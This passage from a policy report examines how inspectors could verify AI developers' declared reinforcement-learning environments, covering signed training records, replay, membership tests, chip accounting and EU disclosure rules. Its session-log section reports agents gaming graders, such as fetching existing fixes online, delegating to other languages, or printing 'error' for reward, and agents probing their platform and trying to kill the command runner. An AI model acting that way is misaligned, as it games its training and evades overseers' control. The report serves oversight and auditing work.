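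Finally, the inspector should compare a random sample of the tasks with their description. Suppose that 1 per cent of the tasks in an environment described as "school mathematics" require the model to plan a cyberattack. A sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, because the chance of missing them all is $0.99^{300}$, or roughly 5 per cent. In an environment the size of `i3-math`, 1 per cent would be 212 tasks. If a developer hid only ten, a sample of 300 would probably miss them all, so for high-risk developers an inspector should have a language model read every task and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

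## Checking the list against the training run

An inspector who has tested all ten of the accountant's environments still doesn't know whether the developer trained the model in them. Records of the training run could settle this, but only if the inspector can tell whether the developer made them up.

### Re-running part of the work

Baker and colleagues set two conditions for believing a developer's account of a training run. The account must be faithful, meaning that running the declared code on the declared data produces the claimed results. It must also be unique, meaning that nobody could feasibly produce the same account without doing the declared work. Repeating the whole run would test faithfulness but take as much compute as the original training, so they propose repeating random parts of it. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals. The inspector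 picks some at random, trains from each one to the next on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved.

Uniqueness is harder to establish. A developer could train a model in a hidden environment and then construct a false history that ends at the same weights. For example, it could join pieces of two real runs. Every piece would replay correctly and only the join would fail, so a random sample would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues suggest also running a test that takes little compute on every piece. A developer could also submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of a data file. To prevent this, an inspector could require code with the structure of gradient descent, in which each new set of weights equals the old set plus a simple function of the gradients.

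Much of this goes back to 2023, when Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a protocol for "proof of training data". They built on proof of learning, a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues in which a verifier re-runs logged pieces of training. Their protocol requires the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, so that a developer can't choose them to make a false training record pass verification. It also uses the fact that models briefly memorise data they were just trained on. If a developer declares that certain documents came just before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict them unusually well.

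The memory test is good at confirming that declared data was present. It is much worse at detecting extra data, according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). An unlisted environment is a source of such data.

Reinforcement learning also rules out a random data order. A developer can shuffle a fixed collection of documents in advance, but rollouts don't exist until the current version of the model produces them. The order of tasks may also depend on how training goes, as it did in *Avalon-M1*, where an automatic curriculum chose environments and tasks as the model learned. Baker and colleagues think an inspector could instead verify that the developer hadn't generated the data in a way that would help to fake a run. For agent training, that means checking the environments.

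### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, records training as it happens. A program running beside the training code writes the record as follows:

1. It opens the record with a one-time number, a hash of the starting weights, and a hash of the code that will update them.
2. Before each update, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state (the running values that the training algorithm carries from one update to the next), and a hash of the batch of training data.
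3. After the update, it records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way.
4. It computes a random number from everything recorded so far, including this update, and uses it to decide whether to replay the update. In the main tests it replayed about 1 per cent. The developer can't tell which updates will be replayed until it is too late to change them.
5. To replay an update, it restores the earlier state, runs the committed code on the same batch, and compares the results.
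6. It signs the entry together with a hash of the previous one, then changes its signing key. Anyone who altered an old entry would break the chain from that point on.

An inspector can later read the record from start to finish on an ordinary processor. They check the signatures, make sure that each update starts from the state where the previous one ended, and look for the released model's fingerprint in the record.

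Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the program hashes a smaller matrix instead. For each weight matrix $\theta$, it computes $\theta Q$, where $Q$ is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than $\theta$, and hashes the result to get a fingerprint. Suppose $Q$ has $l$ columns and someone changes one row of $\theta$ by $\delta$. The fingerprint stays the same only if $\delta Q = 0$. Because any $l$ rows of $Q$ are linearly independent, this requires $\delta$ to alter at least $l + 1$ weights, or 101 if $Q$ has 100 columns. During each replay the program also compares one randomly chosen weight, which is more likely to reveal a change that affects many weights.

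This proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use, so Liu and Sharma also attacked the fingerprint directly. They optimised altered versions of a 100-million-parameter model to keep the fingerprint while changing its behaviour. They couldn't change the behaviour meaningfully without detection.

They tested the whole system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest model, which was split across two chips, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times the memory. It replayed only 1 per cent of updates and almost always caught developers who added, removed or swapped enough data to poison a model.

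The main weakness is that the replays happen on the developer's own machines, so the inspector has to trust that the developer can't alter the recording program or extract its secret keys. Liu and Sharma disguise the code to make this difficult, and call the program's security an engineering assumption. They gave the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to forge a valid record, and it failed, but a frontier developer could use stronger models and far more effort. A version based on cryptographic proofs would need less trust but run more slowly.

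*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the developer commits to a set of checkpoints after each pass through the data, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments of training. The verifier also trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics with the developer's. The method does not rely on a program inside the developer's system.

Because of the reference run, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as many resources as training the model again. The statistics also failed to detect a developer who skipped part of the training and filled the gap with slightly altered copies of genuine figures. Re-running segments could detect this. Among runs that were 10 per cent fake, 31 to 49 per cent passed a check of ten segments, compared with only 2 to 4 per cent of runs that were 30 per cent fake.

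As described, SciCheck doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, so a developer could commit checkpoints from an honest run and submit a different model. Training Witnesses closes this gap.

Neither team tested reinforcement learning. SciCheck's models had at most about 500,000 parameters and handled tasks such as telling cats from dogs. Liu and Sharma say their method works for any self-contained update to a model's weights, which should include reinforcement learning updates. However, all their experiments used ordinary language-model training.

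### From the update back to the environment

If a developer used Training Witnesses for agent training, each batch would contain rollouts and their scores, and the record would contain a hash of each batch. An inspector could ask for every rollout and recompute the hashes to check whether the developer had held any back, which would be much better than taking the developer's word for it.

But the record would start with the finished rollouts. It would show that a text with a score of 1 had changed the model's weights, but not which environment produced the text or why it earned that score. A developer could label a rollout from the hidden simulated company as coming from a spreadsheet, and every signature would still be valid. Liu and Sharma accept a similar limit in their public leaderboard for verified training runs. The leaderboard can certify an evaluation's inputs and outputs, even when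 the evaluation needs an environment, but it doesn't verify the scoring.

Training software doesn't necessarily record which environment each request came from. Avalon-M1's trainer works with any harness that attaches two labels to each request and reports the rewards. One label identifies the rollout and the other identifies the agent, since up to nine copies of the model worked together on a task, but neither identifies the environment. The developers did keep track of environments elsewhere, and adding a third label for the environment would be easy, but an inspector would still need a way to check it.

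One way to check an entry is to replay the environment. The inspector installs the version named in the entry, resets it with the recorded seed, and sends it the actions from the rollout. If the observations and score match the recorded ones, the listed environment could have produced that rollout. In a coding environment, a match is strong evidence, because a developer would find it very hard to invent the output of two hundred shell commands without running them somewhere.

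Replay could settle two of the earlier examples. If the model used the spreadsheet's undeclared browser, its rollouts would contain calls to `open_url`, which would fail in a copy without that tool. If the developer added the tax calculator only to make the product look specialised, the signed batches would contain no genuine rollouts from it.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, used this kind of replay on two simple control tasks. A verifier re-executed the recorded actions from the recorded seeds, and a chain of hashes protected the record from later changes. Liu notes that a match shows the record is consistent with a particular version of the environment, but can't establish that whoever made the record was honest. Liu didn't test replay on different hardware.

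Replaying the environment doesn't show whether the model wrote the actions. A developer might have taken them from a stronger model, which would make the training imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a model on a random sample of its inputs to check its declared outputs. This would be complicated for Avalon-M1 because its developers updated the weights while rollouts were in progress, and those rollouts continued under the new weights. An inspector might need several versions of the model to reproduce one rollout.

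### Why honest rollouts fail to replay

Language-model environments are much harder to replay than Liu's control tasks. If the live web has changed since training, an inspector could feed the developer's saved pages back into the environment, but would then be relying on the developer's copy of what they wanted to check. The inspector might be able to use the search provider's logs to confirm which queries the developer sent and on which dates.

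Judge models' scores can vary, and sometimes the models fail altogether. Avalon-M1's developers found such failures, including timeouts and replies with no verdict, in 11 of their environments.

Timing also makes rollouts harder to replay. Avalon-M1's tasks ended at a time limit measured by a real clock, so an attempt that originally succeeded could run out of time on a slower computer. The agents also worked simultaneously in a shared folder and received each other's messages between turns. To replay such a rollout, an inspector would have to reproduce the order in which nine agents read messages and changed files, so separate records of each agent's actions would not be enough.

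Some recorded scores are wrong because of faults in the environment. Avalon-M1's developers found failures that ended sessions early in 49 environments, caused by problems such as stalled servers and programs running out of memory. They warn that if a fault makes an environment return a score of zero, the trainer treats it as a real result. An inspector who replayed that attempt and got a 1 might mistake the fault for deliberate misreporting.

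The environments also changed during training, as the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. An inspector would have to match each rollout to the version in use at the time. If the declaration listed only one fixed version per environment, many legitimate rollouts would fail the check.

### What session logs reveal

Rollouts can be informative even when they can't be replayed. Avalon-M1's developers extracted a record of each session, with every tool result, every error and the reason it ended. They searched these records for suspicious behaviour, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from hosting sites. They also looked for large groups of identical scores, and reconstructed the work done in the three best sessions in each environment.

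The audits showed that models were often learning something other than what the environment's description suggested. In OpenSWE, a set of software repair tasks, models could find the official fix in the project's history. After the developers removed that history, a later audit found that models had downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. A registry entry describing this environment as "repairing software" would be accurate, but it would omit that the environment largely rewarded models for finding an existing fix online.

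In other environments, models had to build a program from scratch in a particular language. One "Rust" server started a Python server, and one C compiler passed its work to an existing compiler. In an environment for building a WebAssembly interpreter, 53 of 225 sessions ended with the same score. The developers found that a program could get 75 per cent of the best honest score by printing "error" every time.

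In 25 environments, agents also probed the platform they were running on. For example, they tried to shut down the program that carried out their commands. This was especially common in a hacking exercise, where it happened in 23 of 146 sessions. An inspector would want to know about such behaviour but could not have predicted it from the environment's list of tools.

An inspector with access to the logs could adapt these searches to check the declaration, looking for web requests in environments declared to be offline, tool names missing from the entry, and sessions that exceed the stated turn limit. Unlike replay, searching the logs doesn't require a working copy of the environment, so the inspector could scan every rollout. The developers of Avalon-M1 first discovered many kinds of problem in rollouts rather than by reviewing code, which suggests that an inspector who reads only the packages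 will miss a lot.

Developers have to keep the logs where the model can't edit them. Avalon-M1's agents could change almost any file in their sandbox, so the developers recorded every tool call in logs stored outside the sandbox. A developer can still alter logs stored this way.

### How many checks are enough

Replays are slow, so an inspector will have to check a random sample of updates. As with sampling tasks, if 1 per cent of the updates in a training record would fail a check, 300 random checks will catch at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent.

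The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of bad updates and hardly at all on the size of the training run. If only 0.1 per cent of updates would fail a check, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of catching one, and the inspector would need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues use the same calculation to recommend 29 checks when 10 per cent of a run is fake.

Checking a fixed share of updates gives less assurance in reinforcement learning, because a run may have few updates. Avalon-M1, for example, took 200 training steps to raise its average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. If each step were one update, a system that replayed 1 per cent of them would check two on average, and would have a 13 per cent chance of checking none. If 20 of the 200 were bad, it would have only an 18 per cent chance of catching at least one. Replaying a fifth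 of the updates would raise that chance to almost 99 per cent. An inspector could also sample individual rollouts, which are far more numerous.

The calculation assumes that every genuine rollout replays successfully. If 2 per cent fail because of timeouts and changed web pages, 300 checks of an honest run would produce about six failures. If another 1 per cent of rollouts were fake, the inspector would expect about nine. Chance could easily account for the difference, so the inspector would have to investigate each failure. This is a good reason to start with environments that replay reliably and to have developers state in advance how often the others fail.

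The inspector must also keep the choice of checks secret until the developer has committed the whole record. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if an inspector draws ten segments during training and the developer sees the tenth drawn, the developer can safely fake everything that follows.

These checks can't detect training that isn't in the log. If a developer trained the model in an eleventh environment and kept no record of it, the inspector will never draw a rollout from that environment, no matter how many checks they make.

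A continuous chain like the one in Training Witnesses makes this kind of omission harder. If the developer trained the model in the hidden environment after the record ended, the released weights wouldn't match the last fingerprint. If they did it halfway through, there would be a break between two updates. But they could do it before the record began. Liu and Sharma assume that the inspector has the starting weights and that the developer can't hide much in them undetected. In agent training, the starting weights could belong to a model that had already been trained for weeks in the eleventh environment, and the record that followed would still be accurate. The chain therefore has to go back to the first random weights, or to a model that an inspector has already examined. It also has to cover any other model that generated training examples.

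### Looking for traces in the finished model

An inspector without a trustworthy log can look for evidence in the model itself. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether someone with a model's weights can tell which prompts its developer used in reinforcement learning.

Older tests of this kind check whether a particular text is unusually predictable to a model. They work poorly here because reinforcement learning doesn't train a model towards one fixed answer. Liu and colleagues instead compared the finished model with the version from just before reinforcement learning. They had each version write eight answers to every prompt, then measured how often each version was correct and how much the word probabilities had shifted. They trained a classifier to combine these measurements.

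They trained two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, using two common reinforcement learning algorithms. Given one prompt used in training and one that wasn't, the method ranked the used prompt higher 71 to 84 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the best older method scored 65. With a threshold strict enough to wrongly flag only one unused prompt in a thousand, the method identified 7 to 15 per cent of the used ones.

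The results depended heavily on how much the model had learned from a prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with one algorithm, the method ranked prompts correctly 94 per cent of the time if the model's success on them had changed or was only partial. It did no better than guessing on prompts the model could already solve every time. This weakness is less serious because developers often drop tasks that a model always solves, and a prompt that taught the model nothing matters less to an inspector.

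A test that is weak on single prompts could still be useful for a whole environment. Suppose an inspector applied it to 100 declared prompts from the tax calculator and 100 new ones of the same kind. If the developer had never trained on any of them, the test should rank the two groups about equally, and a result as high as 70 per cent would be very unlikely. The study didn't try this approach, which would require new prompts that are truly comparable to the declared ones.

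The inspector also needs the model's weights, the earlier checkpoint, and some examples of used and unused prompts for training the classifier. The classifier's performance fell sharply when Liu and colleagues trained it on one reinforcement learning algorithm and applied it to the other. It was also close to chance early in the model's training and rose as the model improved more on its training prompts than on new ones. A full run went through the same prompts 60 times, so a developer who used each prompt once or twice might leave a much weaker signal.

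The evidence on agents is thin. Liu and colleagues got a ranking accuracy of about 70 per cent on a tool-use dataset, but the reward only checked whether the model had called the right function with the right arguments. They left out programming because their training runs for it were unstable, and they didn't test long attempts in a shell or browser.

Most importantly, the inspector must already have the prompts. They could use this method to test whether a developer had secretly trained on tasks from a public hub, but not to discover an in-house environment whose tasks they had never seen.

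### Accounting for the chips

Another way to look for unlogged training is to ask what the developer's chips were doing. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the hours that the chips were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken. One version of the estimate is

$$\text{hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}},$$

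where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent.

Suppose a developer declares $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations on chips that can each perform $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ an hour. This would take 20,000 chip-hours at 50 per cent utilisation and 25,000 at 40 per cent. If the inspector assumes 50 per cent and the meters show 25,000 chip-hours, the extra 5,000 could be hidden training or ordinary inefficiency. Agent training makes utilisation especially hard to predict, because chips may sit idle while the model waits for a website or a test suite.

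A lot of training could fit into that gap. Each of Liu and colleagues' full runs took about 18 hours on four chips, or 72 chip-hours, so 5,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 69 of them. Their models were small, and a frontier model would need far more, but a short period of training in an eleventh environment could still go unnoticed.

Better hardware could narrow the gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. This processor could sign statements about the work the chip had done, which would make it much harder to train a model without leaving a record. Petrie and colleagues believe some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

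Even a perfect version would leave the environment outside the case. Environments usually run on ordinary servers, so the second processor would have access to the text that reached the model but not the program that wrote it. It could prove that the log included every rollout, but the inspector would still have to replay the rollouts to learn where they came from.

Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. The value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They may suit hidden environments better than most of the technical methods, because people have to build the simulated company, write its tasks and fix its grader, and those people would know that the environment was missing from the list.

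## How agent training runs outside the standards

Prime Intellect published all of INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning environments, but most companies that build environments for AI labs keep theirs private. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies in this business. Almost all have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Most sell closed-source environments under exclusive contracts, so an inspector who searched every public hub would find little of their work.

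### In-house and exclusive environments

Labs are also building more environments themselves. For an article published in January 2026, Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more, at environment startups, newer labs and frontier labs. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" as labs set up their own data teams. The sample is small and the evidence for the trend comes mainly from this founder, but Kourabi and Patel also describe OpenAI building an in-house team to rely less on outside data companies. A lab that builds its own environments avoids the vendor's profit margin, keeps its training priorities confidential, and can use its existing expertise, for example in AI research.

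Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one sold to several labs. If a shared copy of a website costs $20,000, an exclusive one would cost $80,000 to $100,000, and most of the price would be for exclusivity. Rivals could learn from a public registry entry which website the lab had copied, even if the code stayed private. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to stay off public hubs, whether or not they would mind showing an inspector the same information.

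Vendors can help with only part of a declaration. They can describe an environment's tools, tasks and grader, perhaps better than the lab can, but they don't always know what the lab does with it. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning and how much for generating example solutions, the founder said that would be "pretty hard to answer". A vendor could therefore vouch for an entry's accuracy, but only the developer can say which models it trained in the environment. Labs also reuse copied websites for later models, according to Kourabi and Patel, so one purchase may belong in several declarations.

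### How many environments developers use

Developers of open-weight models publish some figures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes 85,267 agent tasks: 50,275 for web search, 24,667 for software engineering, 5,908 for solving problems in a programming notebook, and 4,417 for general work such as planning a trip. An automated agent built 1,827 environments for the general tasks. The search tasks, 59 per cent of the total, used real web search services. The developers describe each type of task and work through one example in detail, which helps researchers, but they do not list the environments.

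Other developers report far more environments. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training a coding agent in about 120,000 environments. *SWE-Universe* (2026) presents a method for scaling up to millions of software engineering environments. Its developers applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and they ran their reinforcement learning in their own framework.

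The research collections listed in *EnvSched* (2026) look far smaller, at 85, 191 and 1,000 environments. Part of the difference comes from how environments are counted, because many coding environments hold a single task each, while the set of 85 holds 953 tasks. But developers have a reason to keep adding environments. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training in 10 environments made a model much worse, training in 100 brought large gains, and training in 526 improved it further.

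Xiaomi has since released about 7,000 of its training tasks, with graders. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of environments for general professional work and others for coding, visual design and cybersecurity. For coding, the developers drew on employee requests, data from licensed vendors, and public collections. Each training step used 1,568 tasks, so the released tasks would fill fewer than five steps without repeats, while the developers' charts show at least 30. An inspector could learn a lot about Xiaomi's methods from the release but would probably still lack most of the list of training tasks.

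Public formats are used more widely than public registries. Most of MiMo-V2.6's general environments are private, but the general environments can offer tools through MCP. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes training tasks made from MCP servers in Smithery, a public catalogue. NVIDIA reports in *NeMo Gym* that it uses its own public format in production training. Barber and Denain report that environments often come as Docker containers, and that those for office work may use MCP-style tools, browser control or screenshots. Many private environments may therefore already have an interface that an inspector could use.

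There is much less evidence about the formats that the leading closed labs use internally. The analysts Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic makes its vendors follow specific sandbox frameworks in most domains, to reduce the work of managing more than a dozen vendors. This claim does not come from Anthropic, and it leaves open whether those frameworks resemble any public format.

These sources aren't enough to calculate what percentage of agent training runs outside the standards, because one developer counts tasks, another counts repositories, and a private environment can use MCP without appearing in any registry. Public registries probably cover a small part of agent training at the largest developers, but public formats could describe much more of it if developers chose or had to use them.

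### A rollout function inside the trainer

Early software for reinforcement learning on language models mostly treated a rollout as a Python function inside the trainer, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, explain. Many trainers still let developers write one. The earlier task of repairing a library with failing tests could look like this, with `copy_project` standing in for the developer's own code:

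```python
def rollout(model, task):
    project = copy_project(task.commit)
    history = [task.prompt]
    for turn in range(200):
        command = model.write(history)
        if command == "submit":
            break
        history += [command, project.run(command)]
    return history, float(project.tests_pass())
```

The model can do the same things as in the Gymnasium version and gets the same reward, but the function has no `reset`, `step`, action space or environment name. The harness, environment and grader are all in the same nine lines of code.

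rLLM, an open-source training framework from the University of California, Berkeley, supports this style directly. A developer marks a function with `@rllm.rollout`, writes a second function that scores the result, and passes both to the trainer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MOLT*, describe a framework from NVIDIA in which the command that starts a run gives the location of the developer's agent code and of a file of prompts.

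This kind of training normally leaves a good record inside the company in the training code's history, the settings for each run, and the trainer's logs. The main gap is versioning. A file path such as `agents/math.py`, like Gymnasium's `entry_point`, needs a commit recorded with it to identify which version of the code was used.

A developer's declaration may be incomplete even if its staff act in good faith. If they compiled it by collecting environment packages or registry entries, they would miss every rollout function, because there is no package to collect. To include these functions, they would have to start from the settings of each training run and list whatever code it called.

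### Agent programs with recorded model calls

Developers often want to train a model inside an existing agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex. These programs send requests to a model over a network, so a developer can redirect the requests to a recording server, much as in *AgenticRoboRL*. In Xu and colleagues' system, the server identifies which company's request format the program uses, converts the request, and passes it to the model being trained. It stores the prompt, the model's exact output tokens and their probabilities, then returns the answer in the program's format. The trainer later updates the model using the stored calls and the grader's score.

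*Agent Lightning* (August 2025) described this separation between agent and trainer, which requires almost no changes to the agent's code. rLLM, MOLT and *AgentJet* (2026) offer versions of the same idea. Large developers also train through existing programs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across several versions of Claude Code, as well as OpenCode, Pi and DeepSeek's own harness.

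The coding program a model is trained in can greatly affect what it learns. Xu and colleagues trained copies of one small Qwen model on the same 293 software tasks, each in a different program. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the success rate rose from 3.8 to 26.4 per cent in Codex, but only from 34.6 to 35.2 per cent in Qwen Code. They attribute the large gain to the model learning Codex's unfamiliar tools and working style. A registry entry that listed only the 293 tasks would omit the program used in training.

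A recording server stores a lot about the model's words but little about its surroundings. In Xu and colleagues' example of a stored rollout, the labels give the session, task and harness (`codex`), but not the harness version, the container image or the grader's settings. Much of the missing information is in a separate file, the request that starts the task, which gives the container image, network setting, harness, grader and version of the model in training. An inspector could write much of an entry from these two files.

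rLLM saves model calls in a database and groups them by rollout. Developers can add labels such as a task number or difficulty, but training works without a label for the environment, and Avalon-M1 was trained without one. It would therefore be hard to check from the stored rollouts alone whether the listed environments were the ones used.

A developer who trains a model in a closed-source agent program can't read the program's code and may be unable to describe everything it does. The recording helps here because an inspector could take the tool list from the program's requests to the model instead of relying on the developer's summary.

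### Training on recorded rollouts

A developer can also train an agent while no environment is running. Xu and colleagues had a large Qwen model attempt 1,638 software tasks through Pi and kept the 504 rollouts in which its fix passed all the required tests. They published these rollouts as a dataset, so anyone can now train another model to imitate them.

Imitating another model's output can make a model a far more capable agent without the developer running an environment for that model. MiMo-V2.6's developers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on data that MiMo had generated, then trained it with reinforcement learning. On AutomationBench, which tests work across simulated business applications, fine-tuning raised its score from 5.0 to 30.3 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 33.1. Reinforcement learning helped more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line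 work, where fine-tuning raised the score from 27.0 to 37.1 and reinforcement learning then raised it to 52.8.

The same developers also use a method between imitation and practice. They take a recorded rollout, stop partway through, and have the model write the next turn. A second model, the teacher, then guides it word by word. The model practises on its own output without needing an environment to respond.

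Kourabi and Patel report that labs save rollouts from their copied websites and reuse them in later stages of training, including mid-training, which comes before the main reinforcement learning. A website copy that a lab bought for one model could therefore affect another model that never visited it.

The remaining record is a dataset, and its value to an inspector depends on what its creators kept. Each of the 504 published rollouts includes the project, the starting commit, the problem and the whole conversation, which is enough to trace the task. A dataset containing only conversations might not indicate which environment version or grader was used.

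This route makes it easy to submit an incomplete list. A developer who checked which environments ran during training would find none and might sincerely declare none. A developer who understood that the declaration covers environments used to generate training examples might still not know which ones they were if another company had generated the data. The environment's entry would have to be passed along with the dataset, and with any model trained on it that others train further.

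### Learning from a product's users

Companies with popular products can learn from what their customers do. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, which makes a code editor, as a lab that can turn user data into training tasks. Kourabi and Patel say such data helped Cursor and its rival Windsurf train competitive models without the resources of a large lab.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers study how the model called tools in sessions that employees and outside partners volunteered. They then build imitations of those tools that accept the same inputs and follow the same rules. They also turn the model's failures into new tasks. The resulting environment runs on the developers' own machines, and they could declare it like any other.

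A developer can also train on the sessions themselves. Xu and colleagues describe OpenClaw-RL, a system that serves an agent in real-world settings, collects and judges its rollouts, and trains it. Suppose the accountant's tool worked on real customers' books, and the trainer rewarded it for each change a customer kept. The environment would then consist of thousands of companies' files, software and staff. Nobody could reset it or give an inspector a copy. The reward would also depend on how carefully each customer checked the work.

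Product logs can record what the model did, when, and how the customer responded, although the company may have to delete some of them to protect customers' privacy. Training on customers' use of a product weakens the claim that a registry entry is accurate, because even an honest developer could only roughly describe what the model encountered. The developer could still state the product version, the available tools, the reward rule and the dates. But if customers could connect their own tool servers, even the list of tools would vary between sessions.

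### The cost of wrapping and describing environments

A serious objection to declarations based on public standards is that they can miss in-house training even when nobody is trying to hide it, because the standards are optional and any program can serve as an environment. For example, MOLT is a complete training framework in about 9,200 lines of Python, and a developer can use it without any standard environment. Searching a registry won't reveal a program that was never listed there, but a large developer usually has to keep track of such programs for its own purposes.

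MiMo-V2.6's developers had to mix rollouts from 25 data sources in fixed proportions. Rollouts from the slowest source took 66 times as long on average as those from the fastest, so without careful scheduling the quick tasks would have crowded out the slow ones. For each source, their software tracks how many tasks should enter each batch, how long attempts take, and what share of attempts is useful for training. An inspector would learn more from those records than from a count of tasks.

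DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers monitor tasks "across their full lifecycle" and recheck a task's quality whenever a new training run uses it. This requires knowing which rollouts came from which task and run, which is close to what a declaration requires. The developers also combine models from separate runs and continue training from the result, so a full list of the final model's training environments would have to cover all of those runs.

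Adding a standard interface also often takes little work. MOLT has an optional Gym-style interface, and its example environment takes eight lines of code plus a grading function. Kourabi and Patel describe a company, HUD, whose tools put existing software, such as a game or a spreadsheet, in a container with an MCP server on top. *ToolVerse* (2026) automatically converts tool definitions into working MCP environments. These examples suggest that requiring a standard interface would be a modest burden.

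Some developers of training software disagree. Xu and colleagues write that moving an agent program into an environment interface is difficult and often loses information needed for training. rLLM's developers warn that rewriting an agent for the trainer leaves two subtly different copies of the code to maintain. HUD's task is different, because putting a container around a finished program doesn't change its behaviour. Rewriting the program's main loop to fit `reset` and `step` can change how it manages its memory, divides work among several agents, or decides when to stop.

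A wrapper that takes little work to add may satisfy a rule without helping an inspector. NeMo Gym's catalogue lists Xu and colleagues' whole system as one environment, although the system can run many agent programs on many tasks. A developer could name that environment truthfully and reveal almost nothing about the training. The inspector needs a description of the program inside, and writing it is likely to take more work than adding the wrapper.

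The cost of describing environments depends mainly on how a regulator defines an entry. If each description takes half an hour at $100 an hour, describing DeepSeek-V3.2's 1,827 general environments would cost about $91,000. Describing 120,000 coding environments one by one would cost $6 million, more than twice the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger MiMo-V2.6 model. The grouping rule suggested earlier would turn most of those 120,000 into rows in a task list.

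Developers could also generate much of an entry's text automatically. DeepSeek-V3.2's pipeline produces an environment, tools, a task and a grader together, so the same program could write the fields that describe them. A person would still have to check whether those fields were accurate.

A duty to declare would therefore probably add little work for a large developer that already tracks its training data well. It would add more for one whose teams work separately. Kourabi and Patel say Google DeepMind buys environments in a decentralised way, with researchers on different teams buying what they need. A company like that might first have to compile a list of its environments. A small team may have no catalogue, but it also has fewer environments to describe.

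### Honest gaps and deliberate omissions

Suppose the accountant's developer wrote its simulated company as a rollout function. Staff copied the declaration's list from a hub, so they left the simulation out without meaning to mislead anyone. A wrapper would give the simulation a name and an interface, and a rule requiring developers to list all code that produces rollouts would put it in the declaration. Most of the ordinary practices described above need similar remedies.

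A wrapper wouldn't help a developer who didn't know the environment existed. For example, a developer might buy accounting rollouts generated in a simulated company that ran on the seller's computers two years earlier. The developer would need the seller to supply an entry for that environment, or would have to declare the dataset's origin as unknown. Declaring it unknown is far more useful to an inspector than leaving it out of a list that then looks complete.

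If managers knew about the simulated company and decided not to declare it, they could omit it just as easily whether it was a packaged environment with a detailed manifest or an untidy function. Compulsory registration would make the omission illegal but wouldn't reveal it.

Internal catalogues give an inspector some chance of catching an omission from the declaration. If the trainer drew on eleven sources and the declaration listed ten, an inspector who compared the two would see the difference. To do this, the inspector needs access to the developer's own settings, and those settings must be genuine. The comparison also covers only the runs the inspector knows about, so it could miss an environment the developer used in a separate run and recorded nowhere else.

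## Deciding who must register, in what format and who may see it

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish information about the data used to train their models, but neither asks for a list of training environments. A regulator who wanted such a list would have to extend an existing rule or write a new one.

### What disclosure laws require now

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The template for this summary, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers every stage "from pre-training to post-training", so it includes agent training. But it sorts training content by source, such as public datasets, scraped web pages and user data, and has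 no field for environments.

Suppose the accountant's developer filled it in. If the developer had bought its task prompts as a private dataset that wasn't publicly known, a general description would be enough. The section on synthetic data covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", which seems to exclude a model's own rollouts. In a final section, the developer would give a "narrative description" of any other sources, and could write "simulated office software". It wouldn't have to mention the simulated company's tools, turn limit or grader.

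Companies can also sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the act. The code includes a longer form, on which developers give a general description of the training process in about 400 words, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". That last item is close to a description of what the developer rewarded. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for such models, receives these answers only on request and must keep them confidential. Signatories also agree to supply "any additional information" that the office needs for its tasks. The office might therefore already be able to demand a list of environments, if it could show that it needed one.

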